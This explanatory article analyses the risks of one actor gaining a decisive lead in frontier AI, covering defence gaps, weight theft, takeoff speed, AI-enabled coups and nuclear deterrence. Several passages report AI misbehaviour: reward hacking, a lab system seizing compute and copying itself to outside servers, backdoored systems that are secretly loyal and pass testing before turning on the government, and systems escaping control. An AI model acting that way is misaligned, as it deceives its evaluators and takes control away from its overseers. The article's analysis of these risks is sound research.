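# Risks from rapid AI development by a single well-resourced actor

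## The actor, the lead and the missing defences

One branch of research on the risks of artificial intelligence studies a single actor that gets ahead of everyone else. In this scenario, a state, a company or a rich group builds or obtains a highly capable AI system outside the safeguards that other developers accept, and can use it before anyone has defences against it. The actor is well resourced, meaning that it has the money, computing power and staff to build or run frontier systems, which are the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not. Experts disagree about how far ahead one actor could get and how quickly rivals and defenders could respond.

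Suppose that in month 0 an actor obtains a system that can find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies use. Other developers reach the same capability in month 6, and defenders need until month 9 to repair the flaws the system exposes. For the first six months, only the first actor has the capability. For the next three, several actors have it and the flaws are still open.

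### The defence gap

The defence gap is the date defences are ready minus the date the actor gains the capability. In the case above it is 9 − 0 = 9 months, and the actor's lead over other developers, in calendar time, is 6 months. If rivals reach the capability in month 2 instead, the lead falls to 2 months but the gap stays at 9, unless the rivals use their own systems to help finish the repairs sooner. The gap also differs by developer. It is 3 months for one that reaches the capability in month 6, and minus 3 for one that reaches it in month 12, because defences are ready 3 months before then.

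Secrecy widens the gap because defenders cannot start fixing a flaw until they learn of it. If the actor keeps quiet and defenders learn of the danger only when other developers run into it in month 6, the same nine months of work end in month 15.

A fast actor can widen the gap between the arrival of a new capability and the completion of a defence against it in two ways. First, it may reach the capability earlier than defenders planned for. If they planned for month 0 and will finish their work in month 9 regardless, a capability that arrives three months early widens the gap from 9 months to 12. Second, the actor may produce new capabilities faster than defenders can deal with them. If a new capability appears every three months, starting in month 0, and one team handles them in turn, taking nine months for each, the gap for the first is 9 months. The second appears in month 3 and the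 team finishes with it in month 18, a gap of 15 months. For the third, the gap is 21 months. More defenders working in parallel would clear the backlog, but they would cost more.

Each month of delay in repairing a flaw adds a month to the gap. Someone has to find the flaw, write the fix and test it, and then millions of users have to install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can read it to see where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's work on freely downloadable systems, lists an October 2026 report in which one such system turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had the update.

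The gap can also shrink if the developer shares its system with defenders early, though an actor with hostile plans would not. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a developer usually has a new system for months before the public does. They propose using those months as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms would get early access and patch the flaws the system finds. In the example, if a cautious developer reached the capability in month 0 and shared it with defenders at once, the gap against everyone who arrived in month 6 would be three months, or zero if early access sped up the repairs by three months.

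Treating defences as ready on a single date is a simplification. A large bank may install a fix within days while a small hospital runs the old version for years, so a full account would need a separate gap for each kind of target.

### What makes an actor external

An actor can be external to an agreement because it never signed, or because it signed and is secretly breaking the terms. Much of what developers have accepted so far is voluntary, and a voluntary commitment binds only the company that made it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, name biological and cyber weapons as red lines in such commitments.

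An actor can also be outside a government's jurisdiction. National laws apply to companies that operate in the country, so a government has to influence developers elsewhere by other means, such as export controls on advanced chips. Or the actor may be outside public view, running a system that no regulator, auditor or rival knows about. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that American policymakers were "flying blind" about the systems inside the country's private companies.

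An actor may be external in one of these ways but not the others. A Chinese company that publishes its model is beyond the reach of most American law, but anyone can examine the model. An American laboratory that keeps its system secret is subject to American law, but the public can't see what it has built. A secret state programme could well be external in every way, and a rule requiring domestic companies to disclose their systems would not affect it.

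### Ways to obtain a frontier system

What an actor can do with AI depends on its compute and the model weights it has. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a system, supplied by large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without repeating the training.

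The direct route is to train a model from scratch, which takes the most compute and a skilled staff. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run in 2025 at close to $1 billion. The best hardware is subject to export controls.

A cheaper route is to take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further, for example to remove restrictions or add skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, has been available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since November 2026. Moonshot made it by further training its earlier model K3, whose weights were also public. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes in one common format and about 1.4 terabytes in a heavily compressed one. A single machine with a consumer graphics card can hardly run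 a model of this size. This is one reason why the threat model concerns well-resourced actors and not lone hobbyists.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The actor sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model, though not to its weights, so distillation works poorly against a system its developer keeps in-house.

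An actor who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Delaney and Acharya argue that a thief who wants to be at the frontier, rather than close behind it, has to steal internal models before release. They describe a 2024 security scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1, enough to keep out hobby hackers, to SL5, secure against the most capable attackers. Google stated that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with SL2. Delaney and Acharya also mention a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the company xAI in 2025. Neither design information nor access amounts to having the weights, so these cases are evidence of weak security and not of a stolen frontier model.

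Finally, a developer already at the frontier can withhold a system. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a model that speeds up its own research would also speed up its competitors' research if they could buy access. The company can become external, in the sense of being out of public view, by no longer releasing its best work, without stealing anything or building a new data centre.

### Decisive advantage

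The value of a lead depends partly on recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Human researchers would then no longer set the pace. If the cycle runs fast, an actor that enters it with a small lead may see that lead grow, and each round also gives defenders new problems to fix.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. The online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Some later writers use a stricter definition. The one used in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest,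 2026) requires that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely, which rules out an advantage that rivals would erase in a few years. Patell and Guest also doubt that such an advantage is possible at all, since its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A decisive lead in AI could produce a singleton, because the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

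Bostrom does not treat a singleton as bad in itself, since it could end arms races. One set up in advance might even prevent a single state from seizing a decisive technological advantage for itself. But he worries that a bad singleton would be hard to recover from, because it would have no neighbours. When one country among many turns out badly, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform.

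An actor can do terrible damage without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An attack that ruined the attacker along with everyone else, for example, would still be a catastrophe. The defence gap therefore matters even to people who think world domination through AI is far-fetched.

### Three different harms

In the simplest version of the threat, the actor deliberately uses its advantage against others. It might disable an opponent's infrastructure, extort concessions, or stop other AI programmes by threat or force. Amadori and colleagues, who sort expert opinion into schools, associate this expectation with the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents with little effort. The doctrine assumes that the operators keep control of their system.

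Others expect the operators to lose control. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend even when nobody is checking, is unfinished. Mills (2026) describes one source of trouble in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A training method called reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so it also rewards cheating that works. An actor rushing to keep its lead has less time to find such faults. According to Delaney and Acharya, a faulty system inside a laboratory could take over computing resources, copy itself to outside servers, or pass hidden defects on to the models it helps to train. Amadori and colleagues use the term "extinction doctrine" for the view that losing control of a superintelligent system would probably end in humanity's extinction or permanent disempowerment.

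Fear of either outcome could start a war. Patell and Guest consider a country whose government believes the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it to destroy that country as an independent state. The government might strike first and accept the risk of nuclear escalation. It might do so even if the advantage were not real, or even possible. The American government would not have to own the system either, because foreign officials may see a company's work as an extension of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, in this way. The same fear could push rivals to cut corners to catch up. The studies that Patell and Guest draw on disagree about how likely preventive war is, with estimates ranging from low to high.

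Better alignment makes loss of control less likely, because an actor loses control only when alignment is too weak for it to steer its system. It doesn't reduce the danger of deliberate use, which depends on the actor being able to steer the system, and it increases that danger if the actor is malicious. War can break out even if neither happens, because a rival only has to believe that one of them is coming.

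Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the military or political order. On that view, rapid development by one actor would still affect jobs and the concentration of wealth, but it would not lead to conquest or extinction.

### The frontier in December 2026

Three American companies have the highest-ranked released models as of early December 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's newest public model leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on its release in mid-November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third a day later with 61 (Artificial Analysis,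 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, about three months behind the best public models by Raschka's estimate (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

The ranking of the top models changes quickly. An Anthropic model led on October 27. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put a Google model first, which only selected users could access at the time. Anthropic regained first place in November.

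These rankings leave out unreleased models. Mills, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. People in both companies are now debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

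## The case that one actor could pull far ahead

Some frontier AI developers have predicted that the early leaders will stay ahead permanently. Anthropic once told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues quote the pitch as evidence for the dominance doctrine, whose supporters expect that once recursive self-improvement begins, whoever has the best systems will also improve fastest. President Trump has put the conclusion more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which argues against such a race.

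### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

Bostrom made the classic argument in *Superintelligence*. It turns on the "takeoff", the period in which a machine goes from roughly human-level intelligence to a level far beyond the best human minds. He writes its speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next. In one illustration, which holds recalcitrance constant, the system's capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

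*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his categories of takeoff speed. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or weeks at most. How many projects go through takeoff at once depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors. To estimate that gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted badly.

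| Technology | First to have it | Approximate lead over the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

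A takeoff lasting a few days would be shorter than all of these gaps, so the first project would finish before the second began. If takeoff lasted decades, many projects could go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible for a moderate takeoff. The range of gaps is plausible for software projects, although six state programmes that all needed rockets or reactors are weak evidence for it. Raschka's three-month estimate for open-weight models would be near the low end of that range.

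Two projects can end up far apart in capability even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts twelve months, nine to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with one project starting six months before the other. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. The lead stays at six months throughout, but the gap in capability becomes enormous because the leader enters the steep part of the curve first. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill. The gap between them widens when the one in front goes over the top and starts downhill.

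Bostrom accepts that followers can erode a leader's advantage by copying, but he doubts that this effect keeps getting stronger as the gap grows. A laggard that falls far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, because they depend on technology it doesn't have. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. And if AI systems do the work, there are fewer disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

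### Why the owner might use it

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but didn't conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology, with no vetoes for the great powers. Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet bloc.

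Bostrom asks why people far ahead of their rivals hold back from using their advantage, and whether their reasons would still apply once superintelligence exists. The most obvious reason is the harm they would do. Conquest by atomic bomb would have meant mass slaughter, but a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to do it. People also tend to dislike large gambles. A state won't normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, which discourages people from taking irreversible steps.

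Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five, and the winners could split again. A single AI system acting for itself would have no accomplices to fear, and it might not share the human dislike of gambles. A human owner would still dislike gambles, although AI could make conquest easier and reduce the number of accomplices needed. So Bostrom's argument is stronger for a system that has escaped control than for the government or company that built it.

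### The soft-takeoff argument

A single project might pull far ahead even in the slower takeoff that many researchers expect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once described the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with growth spread over many projects that trade with and copy one another. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast and still estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to take over the world.

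Kokotajlo started from military history, borrowing Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He admitted that he was no historian, but guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships surpassed those steamships a decade or so later.

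If 30 years was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, then 3 years should be enough at 10 times that pace, and less than four months at 100 times.

He argued that one project could get that far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, one project has another 100 secret ones, and its closest rival has 10. The leader can draw on 1,100 ideas and the rival on 1,010. The leader can also use any new ideas that others publish, and its larger stock helps it find more of its own faster.

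To pull far ahead, an actor would have to keep its ideas secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on humans in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. He also didn't expect a project to have to reveal its ideas to get money, since DeepMind's parent company was then spending something like a billion dollars a year on it.

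In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" and one of them is a year ahead. Leaks cut its lead to six months, which he equated to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That range looks too high. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would bring 5 to 50 years of progress, and the pace would have to be 60 times faster to bring 30 years.

Several readers challenged the history. If Germany's 1939 army had been moved to 1910, it would soon have run out of fuel and spare parts that the older economy couldn't supply. The United States invaded Afghanistan with a technological advantage about as large as the one Kokotajlo had in mind and still suffered a political defeat. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from large states and that a company would start from a far smaller base. Christiano argued that a company hoarding its inventions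 would lose the income that its competitors used to invent more. He agreed, though, that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

Kokotajlo found the worst problem himself. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. If a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 30 ideas in 0.3 years. The speedup cuts the lead needed for domination from 30 years to 3, but it also cuts the leader's actual lead from 3 years to 0.3, so the leader is as far from domination as before.

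A leader can keep its lead if it makes most of its progress itself. Kokotajlo pictured two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the gap stays at three seconds. But if nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both cars, which stands for published research, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during a soft takeoff, and that such leads are fairly common, but he no longer believed that a project could easily keep one. He guessed that it could if about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happened inside a single corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

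### A lead of months

That share may be rising. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that nearly all progress on frontier algorithms now happens inside AI companies, and that the leading ones have stopped publishing it. But several companies do this private research, so it doesn't follow that any one of them has 30 percent.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim about what a lead is worth. If AI systems improve themselves rapidly, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because within months a developer could go from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones. He thinks a lead of one to three years could give a developer an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and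 plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's.

Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would match the Gulf War gap, but a one-year lead would fall well short. For a three-month lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run 80 times faster than normal. The claim about months therefore depends on a much faster takeoff than the claim about years, which Aschenbrenner acknowledges with an "if".

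The comparison also overstates the value of a lead that exists only in the laboratory, because the coalition's advantage was in weapons it had already built, with crews who had trained on them. Aschenbrenner answers that the first superintelligent systems might be decisive before anyone deploys them widely, for example by shutting down an opponent's forces through hacking.

### From capability to power

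A lead is useful for conquest only if its holder can act before the others are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, turn this into an inequality. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second actor is behind on the calendar. Suppose the leader needs six months to prepare an attack, its rival is four months behind, and the rival needs three months to prepare a defence. Six is less than seven, so the leader wins. If the rival needs only one month, it is ready in time. The model is about AI systems acting on their own, but the arithmetic also works for a state or a company.

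In this model, every project's takeoff takes the same amount of time, so its length does not directly affect the outcome. Takeoff still matters indirectly, because a more capable system can plan both attack and defence faster. The model therefore does not necessarily contradict Bostrom, who treats takeoff speed as the main factor. Nobody knows how long attack or defence would take. With an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the first system is almost certain to win. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, its chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

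How long an attack takes depends on the method. Cyber operations are probably the quickest, since they need no factories, but the attacker does need unpatched flaws and a way into the networks that matter. Isolating a network from the internet gives only partial protection, and Aschenbrenner notes that hackers have already got into an isolated nuclear weapons programme. But to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to disable nearly all its means of retaliation at about the same time, and causing blackouts or emptying bank accounts wouldn't do that.

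New weapons could threaten forces that hacking can't reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers the effects of fitting a century of progress into ten years. The last hundred years brought jet aircraft, radar, spy satellites and the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that remains. To develop all this, a project would need laboratories, materials, factories and test ranges before its rivals noticed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence.

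A country could also pull ahead more slowly, through economic growth. Aschenbrenner thinks robots that build more robots could raise growth to tens of percent a year. Over a decade, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would expand almost fourteenfold, while one growing at 3 percent would expand by about a third. If the two began level, the faster-growing one would end up about ten times larger. The leader would need energy, raw materials, working robots and ten years in which nobody stops it.

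Starting size also matters. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, which is still large.

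Persuasion might make force unnecessary. Bostrom describes a propaganda campaign so effective that most people in other countries willingly give up their weapons. The campaign would have to reach them through media that their own governments can block, and no past campaign has had anything like that effect. In his review, Kokotajlo describes a more modest version, in which a corporation takes over the American government rather than fighting it. He imagined it doing so through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, and perhaps some dirty tricks. That would require influence over a limited number of officials and voters in one country.

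### Taking a state from within

A group that captures a powerful state gains its army, its economy and its authority over domestic AI companies, so it doesn't have to outgrow the rest of the world from a small base. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people, or even one, might do this. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. Advanced AI could do the work of both groups, so their refusal might no longer stop a coup.

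A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. This is possible only after the state has handed much of its military and administrative work to machines. Alternatively, the leaders of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to them. The systems would behave normally during government testing, then turn on the government after the armed forces deployed them. The project's leaders would have to hide the loyalty from colleagues and outside testers, and win the contract to supply the military.

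A few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to act. This would work only if they controlled who used the systems and the rest of the government had nothing comparable.

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI-enabled coups about as important a risk as a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected. Their report focuses on seizing one country, but they think similar methods could work for the whole world. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator could then stay in power. Past dictators had to worry that their armies would change sides, but a robotic army and police programmed for perfect obedience never would.

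The argument about coups depends on a small group's lead over its own government and fellow citizens, who may not know what the group's systems can do. It doesn't require one country to be years ahead of another.

### How a project could stay hidden

A developer can use an unreleased system to build the next one, and outsiders may not learn of the work for years. Bostrom gives a precedent from mathematics. In 1976 and 1978, academics published two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography. It emerged much later that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

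The number of people who know a project's secrets could also fall. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, though most of them were building or operating the plants. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that only dozens of people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough works, although thousands across the industry had access to the most important secrets. He points out that trading firms keep their methods secret even though an hour's conversation could give away the whole business. Once AI systems do most of the research, a project could stop sharing its secrets with people who previously needed to know them.

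An AI project also gives outsiders much less to detect. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can pick up the tremors from a nuclear test and any radioactive material it releases. A large data centre is easy to see and uses a lot of electricity, but it looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a secret model. Bostrom points out that an ordinary software company could serve as a front, and that only skilled people reading the code would find out. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so even a government that knows about a project may misjudge its strength.

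So far, the leading companies have kept their methods more secret than the existence of their systems. For example, Mills's anonymous sources revealed the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. A project that still needs hundreds of human researchers will probably leak in the same way. One run by a few people and their AI systems might stay secret, though no such project is publicly known.

### What the argument needs

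Most of the premises behind the case for a runaway leader are empirical, though researchers can test only some of them in advance.

1. AI systems can do most AI research, and they get better at it faster than the remaining problems get harder. This is empirical, and developers can measure it in their own work.
2. One actor makes a large share of the world's progress itself and keeps the results from its rivals. This is also empirical, although the figures are mostly private.
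3. A few decades' worth of technology is enough to defeat everyone else. The cases from military history are empirical. Applying them to AI is a judgement by analogy.
4. The leader can turn capability into force, wealth or political control before others have defences. This is empirical too. Tests can show how quickly a system finds software flaws, but not whether it could disarm a nuclear power.
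5. The leading systems all serve one owner or one set of goals. Grace notes that copies of a very capable AI could work for many different parties, and then nobody would have a decisive advantage. Whether this happens is an empirical matter that depends on how developers build and sell their systems.
6. Whoever holds the advantage is willing to use it. This is a prediction about motives, which no measurement of AI systems can settle, and America's restraint between 1945 and 1949 counts against it.

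## The case that rivals and defenders would keep pace

A slightly better AI system may not give its owner power over a rival with a slightly worse one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this with numbered capability levels in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI agent at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work.) People who expect a decisive strategic advantage seem to imagine some level N at which a system's owner can dominate everyone at level N − 1. If progress is continuous, no single step gives that much power, and a leader might have to reach level 30 while its competitors are still at level 15. Much of the case against a runaway leader consists of reasons why nobody would get that far ahead.

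Even an enormous technological gap doesn't guarantee control. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age technology and have violently rejected every attempt at contact. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, uses them to show that a much more powerful actor may still be unable to impose its will by morally acceptable means. The example is weaker than it looks, because outsiders have little to gain from the island and any modern army could occupy it if it were willing to kill the inhabitants.

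An actor with a lead in software would also have to turn it into a lead in weapons to win a conventional war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a country is unlikely to gain military dominance quickly from advances in AI. Armies would still need drones and other weapons in large numbers, and robotics has progressed too slowly to make a sudden jump in production likely.

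### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

A leader could cover fifteen levels quickly if recursive self-improvement kept accelerating, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling chip density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips also run into physical limits. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance.

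Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of research work 100 times faster, while the remaining tenth, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 days, so research speeds up only about ninefold, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that above tenfold.

Still, the chip industry kept up its doubling for decades by adding researchers, and AI systems could add research effort far faster than a company can hire people. The question is whether each gain in capability supplies more research effort than the next gain requires, and most of the historical examples come from fields where better products did little of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns that affect chips and data. They also cite a 2025 reply to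 Thorstad by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson.

If returns do diminish, followers benefit, because pushing the frontier forward becomes harder than catching up with it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that even an intelligence explosion might not give anyone a decisive advantage. Some person or group would have to stay in control of the leading systems, and very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason to doubt that a government or company would end up ruling the world, but it doesn't support the claim that rivals would keep pace, since an escaped system might leave all of them behind.

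### Theft as a leveller

A rival could close a large gap at once by stealing the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, and think no quick fix would bring them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the attackers a company faces at the top of the scale. The largest espionage organisations have more than a thousand people, some of whom try to break into the network while others recruit employees, tamper with hardware before it arrives, or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside.

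Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's security scale, told AI Frontiers that developers have no reliable way to ensure that nobody can extract the weights of a system connected to the internet. But he said that most staff don't need access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Weights would be much harder to steal from a project that served no customers and kept its model off the internet.

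A thief gets a copy of the model as it was on the day of the theft. If the leader is making ten months' worth of ordinary progress every month, weights stolen three months ago are 30 months of ordinary progress behind. The thief also needs chips to run the model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries used all of it to run the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

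Rivals that can't steal a model could try to stop its development with cyberattacks or missile strikes on a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think either could halt development at a site almost immediately, but they are unsure whether governments would take the risk.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. James Fearon, the political scientist whose views on countermeasures Rendall and colleagues cited, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to change this, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's, and a minuscule economy. It would need a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power if it had no nuclear weapons, but its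 arsenal lets it deter countries that have far more soldiers, money and warheads. Fearon concludes that an AI-driven economic boom wouldn't let one country conquer another that had a well-protected nuclear force.

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores and hit them all together, without being able to test the operation beforehand. Suppose the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need 99.995 percent reliability against each launcher.

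The defender can make the attacker's task harder without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys, choose its plans at random, and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to smuggle small bombs into the country or leave them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

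The 13 percent figure depends on the launchers failing independently. An attacker with excellent hacking tools would look for a shared weakness, such as the command system, that could disable them all at once. Fearon thinks that isolated networks and printed code tables could keep the essential links safe, and that an attack on communications alone would work only for a while. He acknowledges that he has no countermeasure against an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five most serious problems in that case.

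Countermeasures also take time to build, and bombs hidden in foreign cities would create dangers of their own. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on an ally's. A nuclear arsenal does not protect citizens whose own government falls to an AI-enabled coup.

### A latecomer in a prepared world

If someone built a single superintelligent agent with its own long-term goals, its prospects would depend on what AI everyone else already had. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected highly capable AI to arrive first as a large collection of services. One service might translate documents, another design chips, and another search code for flaws. AI services would also develop new services, so progress could become very fast without anyone building an agent with its own goals.

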